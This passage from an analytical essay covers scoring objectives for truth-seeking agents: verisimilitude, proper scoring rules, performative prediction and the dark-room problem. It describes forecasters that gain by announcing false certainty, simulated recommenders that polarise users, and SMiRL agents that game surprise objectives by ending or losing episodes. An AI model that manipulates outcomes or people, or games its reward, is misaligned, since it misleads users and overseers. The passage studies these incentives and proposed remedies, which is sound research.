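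- The weather is *Minnesotan* if it is hot if and only if it is rainy. Hot, rainy days and cold, dry days are both Minnesotan.
- The weather is *Arizonan* if it is hot if and only if it is windy.

The true description, "hot, rainy, windy", then becomes "hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan". The belief "cold, rainy, windy" becomes "cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan", because the day would be rainy and windy without being hot. That belief now has three errors, while "cold, dry, still" becomes "cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan" and has only one.

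| Description | Errors in the usual words | The same description in the new words | Errors in the new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (true) | 0 | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The two vocabularies are logically symmetrical. We might call "Minnesotan" an artificial compound of "hot" and "rainy", but someone who grew up with the new words could equally call "rainy" an artificial compound of "hot" and "Minnesotan", because the weather is rainy if and only if those two are both true or both false. An agent free to choose its words after the event could turn three errors into one without learning anything about the weather.

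A description has the same content in either vocabulary. Both vocabularies describe the same eight possibilities, and each of the four descriptions rules out seven of them. The three false descriptions therefore have equal content, so content can't be used to rank them. Ranking errors requires some further structure that makes some possibilities closer to the truth than others, and here the choice of words supplied it.

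The most direct reply is that some predicates are privileged because they pick out real features of the world, or "carve reality at the joints". On this view, "hot", "rainy" and "windy" are privileged, while "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" are not. Many metaphysicians accept such a distinction for other reasons. The philosopher David Armstrong held that science has to discover which features are genuine, and that the basic terms of our best physics are the best guess so far at what those features are.

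This creates a problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with the same example. Suppose an agent learns only that it is rainy. If the usual words are privileged, the agent can conclude that "cold, rainy, windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry, windy", because the two descriptions differ only about rain. If the new words are privileged, this no longer follows. On a hot, rainy, windy day, "cold, rainy, windy" would be further from the truth, with three errors instead of two. So until the agent knows which predicates are privileged, it can't tell whether it is getting closer to the truth. It could spread its credence over several candidate vocabularies and average the results, but it would need some evidence about which features are genuine, such as which of them enter into causes and effects.

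The choice of privileged terms creates another problem for the designer. If the terms come from fundamental physics, they probably don't include "hot", "rainy" and "windy". An agent scored in terms of particles and fields might get very close to the truth about a storm and still have nothing useful to tell a farmer. If the designer chooses the ordinary words because people care about rain, then human interests determine what counts as close to the truth.

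Tichý instead denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. In one vocabulary, "hot, rainy, windy" is next to "cold, rainy, windy". In the other, the supposed translations of these lie at opposite corners, so on this view they can't be translations. This removes the contradiction, but two groups of forecasters, each using a different vocabulary, could then make corresponding guesses about the same weather, and one group would be close to the truth while the other was far from it. To say which group had done better, we would again have to say which vocabulary was better.

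Even with a fixed vocabulary, an agent scored on closeness to the truth can score worse after learning something true. Suppose it believes that there are either seven planets or a hundred, and its score is the average distance of those numbers from the true number, eight, so lower is better. Its score is 46.5. If it then learns that there are more than seven planets, it concludes that there are a hundred, and its score worsens to 92.

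### Similarity and the table of random digits

Treanor's similarity measure is an attempt to say how much somebody knows without counting sentences or truths. In *The Measure of Knowledge*, Treanor first considers measuring knowledge by the most remote possibility that a person can't rule out. The less that possibility resembles the actual world, the more ignorant the person is. This explains why learning that there are electrons adds more knowledge than learning that a certain shirt has an even number of threads, since a world without electrons would be very unlike ours. But the proposal, like the content measure, implies that learning mathematics adds no knowledge. It also implies that someone who knew every microphysical fact would learn nothing from chemistry or biology, assuming that the microphysical facts settle all the others.

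Treanor therefore compares the world directly with a person's picture of it. A picture can be more or less similar to its subject even if it leaves some details open, just as a portrait of Genghis Khan can be a good likeness without showing what year he was born. On this view, a person knows more when their picture is more similar to the world. Similarity can't be measured by counting shared properties, because an apple and Mount Everest share infinitely many, so some properties have to matter more than others.

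A fixed table of a million random digits is a good test for measures of content, because it has a great deal of content and almost no interest. No digit follows from the others, so memorising the table isn't padding. If all possible tables are equally likely, the digits carry about 3.3 million bits. A designer who rewards content would have to value the table above three million scientific discoveries of one bit each. An objective based on information gain has the same problem.

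Measuring truth by similarity between worlds gives a much better result for the book. Two worlds that differ only in the digits of one book are nearly alike, so learning the digits barely improves an agent's picture of the world. Treanor makes the same judgement about Jones and his tape-measure readings.

The judgement is plausible, but it depends on giving the digits very little weight, and Treanor doesn't explain where the weights come from. The proposal also requires overall similarity to be objective, and Treanor acknowledges that someone still has to answer the well-known objections to that idea. Miller's example is a problem for the proposal too, because which of the two pictures was more like the weather depended on which features were counted.

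Low weights also mean that errors barely lower the score. If the exact digits hardly affect how similar a picture is to the world, an agent could make up a million digits instead of reading the book. About nine in ten would be wrong, but the invented table would look just like the real one. Treanor avoids this by measuring only knowledge, which excludes false beliefs. An objective that rewarded only similarity would need a separate penalty for error, and someone would have to choose its size.

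The value of the digits can also change while the similarity stays the same. If the book turned out to be the key to an encrypted archive, its digits would be well worth knowing, but the agent's picture of them would be no more accurate than before. Treanor can accept this, because the measure concerns how much a person knows, not how much that knowledge is worth. A designer who wanted an agent to memorise the key and ignore every other table would have to specify that separately.

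## Accuracy rewards when a forecast changes its subject

Scoring an agent's credences with a proper scoring rule avoids much of the trouble with counting truths or weighing their content, but it rewards honesty only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that most work on scoring rules relies on this assumption, which McCarthy spelt out in 1956. The assumption is safe for rain, but much less so for bank runs, epidemics and anything else that depends on people who read forecasts.

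### Why honest forecasts score best

The Brier score is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A credence of 0.7 in rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the credence the forecaster gave to what happened. Both are losses here, so lower is better.

Suppose the forecaster's real credence is q and it announces p. Its expected Brier loss is

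q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is a penalty for announcing anything other than q. The second doesn't contain p, so the announcement doesn't affect it. If the forecaster's credence is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for announcing it honestly, 0.25 for announcing 0.9 and 0.30 for announcing certainty. The expected logarithmic score splits in the same way, into the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p, plus the entropy of the event.

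Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. If the loss were the distance between the credence and the truth, rather than its square, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by being honest and only 0.30 by claiming certainty.

The argument for honesty treats q as fixed. The second term, q(1 − q), is 0.25 when the event is a coin toss and 0 when it is certain to happen or certain not to. A forecaster that can influence the event can reduce this term by moving q closer to 0 or 1. This may be worthwhile even if it increases the first term.

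### Promotion, Leap and Imps

The philosopher Hilary Greaves explored this possibility in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), with a series of stories about people whose credences affect the facts.

In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, and Alice can't hide how confident she is. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. The only credence that matches the resulting chance is 0.5. It also has the lowest expected Brier loss, so maximising accuracy leads to the sensible credence in this case.

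In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and a credence of x that he will succeed gives him a chance of x of succeeding. His expected loss is therefore x(1 − x), which is 0 whether he is certain of success or certain of failure. If he cares only about accuracy, he has no reason to prefer crossing the chasm to falling into it.

Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* uses a safer version, in which a reliable yoga teacher tells a pupil that the chance of managing a handstand will equal the pupil's confidence. If the pupil starts with a conditional credence of 0.5, the usual rule for learning from evidence leaves the pupil's credence at 0.5, but maximising expected accuracy requires the pupil to become certain of either success or failure. Greaves accepts that only the extreme credences are rational in such a case, but Carr does not.

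The Imps case is harder to accept. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each has a chance of 1 − y/2 of coming out, where y is her credence that the first child is there. If she believes her eyes, y is 1 and each of the ten has a chance of 1/2. Her best credence for each is then 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25 per child and 2.5 in total. If she instead becomes certain that no child is in front of her, all ten come out. She can be certain of that too, so her only loss is 1 point for denying what she sees.

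Between these extremes, her expected loss is

(1 − y)² + 10 × (y/2)(1 − y/2) = 1 + 3y − 1.5y²

This penalty rises steadily from 1 to 2.5 as y goes from 0 to 1, so she scores better the less confident she is about the visible child. Confidence 0 still beats confidence 1 with only five children in the summerhouse, while with four both give a penalty of 1.

### Counting the false conjunctions too

Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, reply that the calculation leaves out most of Emily's beliefs. If she is certain that the first child is absent and that the second will come out, she is also certain of the false conjunction of the two. A score of her accuracy should include every proposition she can build from the original eleven.

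They have a more ordinary reason for counting this way. Ankita expects one storm in the week, with a 75% chance that it comes on Wednesday and a 25% chance that it comes on Thursday. Bojan forecasts no rain all week. The storm comes on Thursday. Added up over the days, Ankita's Brier loss is 1.125 and Bojan's is 1, so Bojan scores better even though Ankita was right that there would be a storm. Also scoring the claim that it will rain at some point in the week raises Bojan's total to 2 and leaves Ankita's unchanged.

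In Imps, there are 2,048 complete descriptions of which of the eleven children are outside. An honest Emily divides her credence equally among the 1,024 that include the visible child. Her Brier loss, summed over all the descriptions, is just under 1. If she takes the bribe, she is certain of one false description and gives the true one no credence, so her loss is 2. Joyce and Weatherson prove that scoring all the propositions ranks the two options in the same order. The bribed Emily would be completely wrong about half of the propositions, which would give her the worst Brier score possible with coherent credences.

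This defeats the bribe as Greaves described it, but Emily can take a smaller one. If she lowers her credence in the visible child to 0.4, each of the other children has a 0.8 chance of coming out. Her expected loss over the 2,048 descriptions is then 0.994, slightly better than the 0.999 for honesty. The difference is much larger under the logarithmic score. If Emily is honest, her surprise at the complete truth is 10 bits, the same as for ten fair coin flips. If her credence in the visible child is about 0.06, her surprise averages about 6 bits, roughly 4 for that child and 2 for the other ten.

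Joyce and Weatherson acknowledge that they have ruled out only bribes that require certainty in a maximally specific falsehood. In their counterexample, somebody who raises a credence from 0.9 to 0.91, against the evidence, makes another proposition certain when it would otherwise be a toss-up. The expected loss over the four complete descriptions falls from 0.59 to 0.18. Counting every proposition is a good rule for other reasons, as the storm shows, but it only changes how much accuracy must be gained elsewhere to outweigh a misplaced credence.

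### Fitting the world or changing it

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, object to the trade itself. They borrow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the notes. Desires are like the list because they set a standard for the world, while beliefs are like the notes because they have to match the world.

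On this view, Emily's state of belief and her act of adopting it need separate assessments. If all she wants is accuracy, taking the bribe is the best act, because it has the best effects. But once she has taken it, she knows that another state, with the same beliefs about the ten children and certainty that the first child is there, would fit the world better than her own. Konek and Levinstein conclude that the bribed state is irrational. They compare taking the bribe to buying a partner socks for a birthday and slipping them a pill that makes them want socks, where the gift matches the desire but the match came about in the wrong way.

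The test gives plausible answers in Greaves's other cases, permitting only 0.5 in Promotion and any credence in Leap. Oddly, though, no credence passes if Alice's boss will certainly promote her when her credence is below 1/2 and certainly won't otherwise, because each credence gives her conclusive evidence for a different one. Konek and Levinstein accept that she can't avoid being irrational, and blame the situation.

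A more serious objection, from Carr, is that ignoring a belief's effects saves the usual rules of probability but gives up the explanation that people should follow them because belief aims at truth. Marxen makes a similar point with a car trader in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*. The way a car got its market price doesn't make it valuable, but a trader who knows that buying the car will change its price should still account for the change. If accuracy is the goal, it is hard to see why an agent should ignore one way of getting it.

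Marxen also shows that such cases are common. Sony has to do unpleasant preparation for a mathematics course and has a 50% chance of doing badly. If he became certain that he would do badly, he would skip the preparation and almost certainly be right. A credence of 0.5 gives him a penalty of 0.25, while certainty of failure gives him a penalty close to zero. Joyce and Weatherson's reply doesn't help, because Sony need not believe anything false. James Joyce has separately proposed that a tempting state should count against an honest one only if the agent would still prefer it after adopting it. This test rules out Emily's bribe but not Sony's pessimism, which fits his prospects well once he has given up. Richard Pettigrew's suggestion that people's intuitions go wrong only in bizarre cases is also less convincing here, because Sony's case is ordinary.

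The blog post *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* gives a different account of Emily's mistake. It compares her with David Christensen's example of a man who can download an expert's beliefs about fish. Using the device seems acceptable even if he loses a few true beliefs and acquires a false one, as long as he gains many equally important truths. Emily's false belief, however, either conflicts with what she sees or requires her to think that her senses are unreliable, and truths about who comes out to play can't make up for that. If this is right, the trouble with the bribe is partly that a plain accuracy score weights all propositions equally.

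Konek and Levinstein's distinction has a further limit when applied to a machine. Emily must deceive herself to collect the bribe, but a forecasting program only has to publish a number that differs from its own estimate, and its internal state can still fit the world perfectly. Publishing is an act, and on their account the best act for an agent that cares only about accuracy is the one with the most accurate results.

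### A forecast that pays for false certainty

Suppose a program announces a probability p for some event, and people's reactions make the chance of that event 0.2 + 0.6p. The only announcement that matches the chance it produces is 0.5. The expected Brier loss again has two parts:

| Announced p | Resulting chance q | Penalty for mismatch, (p − q)² | Remaining uncertainty, q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
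|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The total simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), so the honest announcement has the worst expected score. The program does best by claiming certainty about an event that remains uncertain. Announcing 0 and announcing 1 have the same expected score, although the event is four times as likely after an announcement of 1. If the event is a bank run, a tiny asymmetry elsewhere in the score could decide whether the bank faces a 20% or an 80% risk.

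Switching to the logarithmic score stops the program from announcing 0 or 1, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite, but it doesn't make the announcements honest. The best announcements are about 0.17 and 0.83, which give an expected loss of 0.96 bits, compared with 1 bit for announcing 0.5. When the program announces 0.17, the real chance is about 0.30 by its own calculation.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied cases like this one in general in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A performative prediction is one that changes the outcome it is about. They call such a prediction honest if it equals the forecaster's credence after making it. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one honest prediction in which some other prediction scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions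 about how predictions influence outcomes, an honest prediction strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never optimal. In 948 random simulations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring prediction was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities in straight-line distance.

Their results allow a partial repair. If there are only two outcomes and the designer knows a limit on how strongly the forecast can influence them, some scoring rule keeps the error as small as the designer likes. But any such rule makes the stakes extremely uneven. A human expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy on probabilities near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy on those near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. For a two-outcome model with audits, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also presents a class of rules that removes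 the incentive to manipulate.

Even an honest forecaster may be able to choose between futures when its forecast affects the outcome. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's program predicts the probability of a bank run, and predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both the 10% and 90% predictions, regardless of which outcome the depositors would prefer.

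### Retraining and recommendation

Machine-learning researchers encountered the same problem in systems that developers retrain on fresh data. Juan Perdomo and colleagues coined the term "performative prediction" in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which developers fit and deploy a model, and its predictions then change the data. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that its own deployment produces. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model's deployment produces. In the example above, announcing 0 or 1 is optimal and announcing 0.5 is stable.

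Simple retraining often leads to the stable prediction. Suppose developers release a forecast of 0.9, observe a frequency of 0.74, and release that as the next forecast. If they keep doing this, the forecasts continue to 0.64, 0.59 and so on towards 0.5. The developers treat the frequency as fixed at each step, which is close to what Konek and Levinstein ask of a believer. In Promotion, though, the same procedure would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. In Leap, it would never move from the first forecast, so that arbitrary number would determine Bob's chances.

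In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), an inventor trains a machine only to predict. Several colleagues explain to the inventor how such a machine might come to favour self-fulfilling prophecies, especially ones that make the world easier to predict. This depends on what the training selects for. Training that corrects each forecast towards the observed result doesn't reward the machine for having changed that result, but training that keeps whichever machine has the best record does.

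Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos people see next, provide some evidence on this point. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike simulated a recommender whose suggestions could change its users. When they added an outer training loop that selected for good performance, the system improved its results partly by changing the users it served. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh simulated readers of political content. Their program learnt to polarise readers early on because polarised readers responded more consistently to later recommendations.

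In both studies, the researchers wrote the rules by which recommendations changed people. The results show that a learning program can find and use such rules, but they don't measure how much real platforms change their users. Commercial recommenders also usually aim for clicks or viewing time, so they are only a partial test of what a pure accuracy reward would do.

### Asking for conditional forecasts

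Sometimes no honest forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 1/2. Many cases occur unless distancing prevents them, so a forecast above 1/2 leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many. They propose asking instead for a forecast under each policy. The forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whichever policy the government chooses, provided the forecast affects the cases only through that choice.

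A correct conditional forecast doesn't always get the best score. Suppose policy A leaves a 50% chance of an outbreak and policy B a 90% chance, and the government chooses whichever has the lower forecast. An honest forecaster leads the government to choose A and expects a Brier loss of 0.25. If the forecaster falsely says that A makes an outbreak certain but honestly gives 90% for B, the government chooses B and the expected loss falls to 0.09. The false forecast goes undetected because the government never tries A. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual proper scores fail in this way quite generally, even when a correct conditional forecast exists.

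One proposed solution makes the forecaster's score depend on the decision-maker's preferences about outcomes. This can remove the conflict in the example, but the designer then has to specify which outcomes are good, and the score no longer measures accuracy alone. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also separates the need for accuracy from the wish to steer events. For example, a doctor who predicts an illness usually hopes that treatment will prove the prediction wrong.

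Their other solution penalises only the estimated gap between the forecast and the probabilities it produced. It keeps the (p − q)² term of the Brier loss formula and drops q(1 − q), so a forecaster gains nothing by making events more predictable. If the same announcement leads to two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages exactly (p − q)². For the program with the chance of 0.2 + 0.6p, the average penalty would be 0 at a forecast of 0.5 and 0.04 at either extreme. This solution is attractive when a forecast applies to many similar cases, such as patients with the same test result. A single election or bank run has only one outcome, and the product needs two.

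### Forecasts that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed in 2017 to score an AI forecaster only on forecasts that nobody reads until the event is over. Before each forecast, a random device decides whether to seal it or let people read it, and the forecaster doesn't know which was chosen. An ordinary proper scoring rule then works again, because the forecaster's score depends only on outcomes its forecasts can't affect.

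The drawback is that these forecasts give the chance of an event if nobody sees the forecast, which can differ from the chance once people have read it. Suppose the event in the earlier example has a chance of 0.3 when nobody sees a forecast. The forecaster will announce 0.3, but once people read this, the chance becomes 0.38. Authorities preparing a flood warning may want the first number, since it shows the risk if nobody acts. Investors who want to know what will happen after everyone has read the forecast need a different kind of forecast.

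The method also provides little feedback. If the device seals one forecast in a hundred, the operators get one score for every hundred events. Sealing a forecast prevents only that forecast from influencing events. If earlier forecasts that people read can make later events more predictable, a forecaster that maximises its total score over time still has an incentive to manipulate those events.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, makes a more ambitious proposal for a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories about the world from data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Training would aim to make these probabilities match those that Bayesian reasoning would give on the available evidence. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to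 develop the idea.

In the Brier formula, this means holding q fixed while training adjusts p. If the target is a credence that follows from evidence already collected, the program gains nothing from what people do after reading its answer. This removes the reward for false certainty, whereas a more sophisticated scoring rule only tries to offset it. It would also remove the incentive to make events easier to predict by physically simplifying the world.

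A Scientist AI's predictions would still have effects even if it had no stake in the matter. If asked about the bank, it would have to choose among several answers, each of which would come true if announced. It could instead give a forecast for each possible announcement, as in Boeken and colleagues' conditional forecasts, but people would then have to choose which announcement to make.

Developers could also restore the incentive by accident. Suppose they train a hundred predictors that have no incentive to influence outcomes, then keep the ones with the best Brier scores on live public forecasts. If announcing a forecast p makes the chance of the event 0.2 + 0.6p, predictors that happen to announce 0 or 1 will tend to beat the honest ones, with an expected score of 0.20 against 0.25 (lower is better). Krueger and colleagues' outer training loop had this kind of effect. To avoid it, developers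 also need to select predictors using data that the predictions could not have changed.

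## Minimising prediction error: the dark-room problem

An agent whose objective is to minimise prediction error may do best in a dark, silent room. A forecaster that can only publish numbers depends on its readers to make events more predictable, but an agent that can move around and handle things can reduce its error more directly, by leaving a place where it predicts badly or stopping whatever it is failing to predict.

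Most of the debate about this behaviour concerns brains rather than machines. Critics raised it as an objection to the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that everything an organism perceives, learns and does serves to keep its surprise low.

### Two ways to lower free energy

The theory starts from the fact that living things survive only in a narrow range of conditions. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, give the example of a fish. A fish that is doing well is nearly always in water, so being out of water is improbable and therefore surprising in the technical sense, which doesn't depend on what the fish feels.

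An organism can't usually calculate its surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can calculate free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. Let o be what the organism observes, s the hidden causes, p its model of how causes and observations go together, and q(s) its current guess about the causes. In bits, the formula in *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) is

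F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − log₂ p(o)

The last term is the surprise. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the organism's guess and the credences Bayes' theorem would give it, and is never negative.

Suppose an animal in a burrow has a credence of 0.1 that the back entrance is open. It expects a draught with probability 0.9 if the entrance is open and 0.1 if it is closed. It then feels a draught, which had a probability of 0.18, so the surprise is about 2.5 bits. If the animal keeps its old credence, its free energy is 3.0 bits. Raising its credence to 0.5, as Bayes' theorem requires, lowers the free energy to 2.5 bits, the same as the surprise, and no further change in credence can lower it more. But the animal can also lower the surprise itself by blocking the entrance to stop the draught. Under its original expectations, still air has a probability of 0.82, so the surprise is then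 only 0.3 bits.

### The dark-room argument

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss the obvious objection, which one can set out in steps:

1. An organism acts so as to keep its long-run surprise as low as possible.
2. Nothing happens in a dark, silent room, so an occupant can predict everything it will sense.
3. Many organisms could find such a room and stay there.
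4. So they would stay there.
5. They don't.

If steps 2 and 3 are right, step 1 must be false. But if a designer builds step 1 into a machine, the argument stops at step 4, which describes a perverse optimum.

Friston and colleagues respond to the dark-room problem by arguing that surprise depends on the organism's own expectations, so a dark room is surprising to a creature that expects food and light. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) expresses this as a difference between the entropy of an organism's states and their long-run surprise under a particular model. Suppose a creature expects darkness 1% of the time and eight kinds of daylight scene equally often the rest of the time. A meadow that shows it these daylight scenes at random has an entropy of 3 bits and causes about 3 bits of surprise per glance. The dark room has an entropy of 0 but causes 6.6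 bits of surprise per glance. Another species could have the opposite expectations, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) notes that a bat might well expect to be in a dark room.

The reply is right about the definition, but it works only if the creature's expectations change little with experience. Suppose its initial expectations count for as much as 100 past glances, one of them dark, and it updates them with each new glance. After 100 glances in the dark room, it gives darkness a probability of just over 1/2, so the next dark glance carries about 1 bit of surprise. The total surprise over those 100 glances is about 195 bits, compared with about 300 in the meadow. A patient creature that learns this way should therefore accept the high surprise at first and stay.

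### Predictions or desires?

Sun and Firestone argue in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that the familiar solutions are weaker than they look. Appealing to hunger, for example, doesn't obviously solve the problem, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying there with eyes shut: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

Sun and Firestone accept that a creature would leave if it firmly predicted that it doesn't linger in dark rooms, but they worry that such predictions can explain anything. If people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds, no behaviour could count against the theory. They compare this to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky had objected that Skinner's claim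 is either false, or it is true only because "reinforcing" no longer means anything definite.

Another puzzle is why a prediction should lead to action at all. A thirsty person who predicts drinking but isn't drinking can remove the error by finding water or by dropping the prediction, and the second is often easier. The theory could make "I drink when I'm thirsty" impossible to revise, but people do revise it when they are fasting or learn that the water is unsafe.

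In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that organisms make optimistic predictions and give some of them high precision, or confidence. A starving animal still expects normal blood sugar, and the resulting error drives it to look for food. Some of these predictions are innate, and others come from habit or from other people. In a hunger striker, expectations about politics temporarily have higher precision than expectations about the stomach. A prediction can also start as a goal and later be revised like any other belief, as when a child who expects to be brilliant at maths gets enough bad results.

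Sun and Firestone's reply, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, adds a drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that every bodily expectation comes true. Few people would stay in this "Homeostatic Room" either. If people leave because they optimistically predict hikes and friends, the theory has to explain what makes a prediction optimistic, and the natural answer is that it matches what the person wants. Pessimistic predictions are a further problem. Someone who expects to drink too much may ask friends to keep watch. But if people act to make their predictions come true, the friends, who now also expect heavy drinking, should help the person drink.

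I think the critics are right that the expectations function as desires. Buckley and colleagues write, without meaning it as a criticism, that an organism's expectations "effectively encode the organism's desires". Van de Cruys and colleagues can reply that they have at least explained how an organism acquires its goals, by the same process through which it learns everything else. That would be an achievement if the theory predicted which expectations will resist evidence. In a separate letter, Klein points out that a theory can fit all the behaviour and still be wrong about how the brain produces it.

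The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has recently raised a version of the objection. A review essay on the book *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers him with the point made in 2012 that surprise is always relative to a model.

### Expected free energy

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, give the other published reply to Sun and Firestone. An organism that plans ahead should accept some surprise now if it learns something that will reduce surprise later. Such an organism minimises expected free energy, which one can write as

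expected free energy = expected surprise, judged by what the agent expects or prefers to observe − expected information gain

An action scores better if it leads to the observations the agent prefers, and also if it is likely to change the agent's beliefs about the world. Seth and colleagues say that the second term follows from the mathematics when the agent plans over a sequence of actions, so nobody has to add it by hand. They also note that expected free energy has several definitions, so a designer still has to choose a definition.

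The formula makes it possible to separate curiosity from preference. Suppose an animal in a dark burrow knows that there is food in one of four places outside, each equally likely, and that a single trip will show which. The trip yields 2 bits of information. If the animal's expectations give darkness a probability d and daylight 1 − d, its scores are as follows, with lower scores better:

| Expected share of darkness, d | Stay in the burrow | First trip outside | Later trips |
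|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | −1.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | −0.26 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.32 | 3.32 |

The animal in the middle row expects to spend most of its time in the dark but still goes out once to look around. It explores even though its expectations include no preference for daylight. Once it knows where the food is, going out yields no more information, and staying in the burrow scores better. The animal in the bottom row never leaves, while the one in the top row would go out even if there were nothing to learn. So the theory predicts some exploration, but where the animal ends up depends on d, which the formula doesn't determine.

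Sun and Firestone make a similar point using people who replay a favourite song and terminally ill people who take an exciting trip. Neither activity promises much improvement in later predictions. They also ask how long the "long term" is, since a day, a lifetime and the history of a species would give different results. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters or poetry in detail, and describe the free-energy principle as a framework that generates testable hypotheses but isn't one itself. This may be a reasonable defence of a research programme, but a framework isn't enough to build a machine, because the designer also has to specify the preferences and the time horizon.

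### Programs trained to avoid surprise

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) describes a learner that starts without such preferences. During each episode of a game, the learner keeps a statistical model of the states it has been in so far. Its reward for entering a state is the negative of the state's surprise under this model, so it gets the most reward by returning to familiar states. The learner resets the model at the start of each episode.

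In a small version of Tetris, where pieces fill the board unless the player clears rows, the program learnt near-perfect play without seeing the game's score, because a clear board is the easiest state to return to. It also dodged fireballs in the shooting game Doom and steadied a simulated humanoid robot at the edge of a cliff. Programs rewarded for novelty instead stacked Tetris pieces in ever new patterns and made the robot jump off the cliff.

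Berseth and colleagues chose these tasks because they are unstable, so surprising things happen even if the agent does nothing in particular. They measured this by comparing the entropy of the states reached by a random player, a surprise minimiser and a novelty seeker. Their index adds the two trained agents' changes in entropy relative to random play. A negative number means the minimiser lowers entropy by more than the novelty seeker raises it.

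| Game | Random play | Surprise minimiser | Novelty seeker | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 5.2 | 18.6 | −10.4 |
| Space Invaders | 206.5 | 196.3 | 208.4 | −8.3 |
| Gravitar | 167.8 | 141.3 | 198.6 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | 180.0 | 177.1 | 197.2 | +14.3 |

Tetris has a lot of disorder for the minimiser to remove, and removing it takes skill. There is little to learn in Berzerk, because random play is already almost as orderly as the minimiser's best play.

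An appendix to the paper, however, reports that in Doom the program learnt to end the episode as soon as possible, which returned it to a familiar starting position, so the researchers had to make it invulnerable during training. In Tetris, it quickly stacked pieces into a single tower and lost. The researchers then reset the board after each loss and continued the episode, so that the program could no longer avoid surprises by losing. The good Tetris play therefore depended partly on the researchers removing the game's equivalent of a dark room.

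*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* compares an agent that minimises surprise with one that maximises it in two simple worlds. In the first, butterflies move at random until the agent catches them. The minimiser catches them, because a caught butterfly causes no more surprise, while the maximiser leaves them alone. The second world is a motionless maze with a goal. The minimiser stands still, and the maximiser explores and finds the goal.

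The paper's third agent chooses before each episode whether to seek or avoid surprise. It learns to favour whichever objective moves the entropy of its states further from that of a random agent, in either direction. In the maze, it settled on seeking surprise and reached the goal. With butterflies spread over a large map, it settled on avoiding surprise and caught more than half of them. On a small map, though, even a random agent catches most of the butterflies, and the third agent settled on seeking surprise, which meant avoiding them. It still changed the amount of surprise, but no longer did what the designers wanted.

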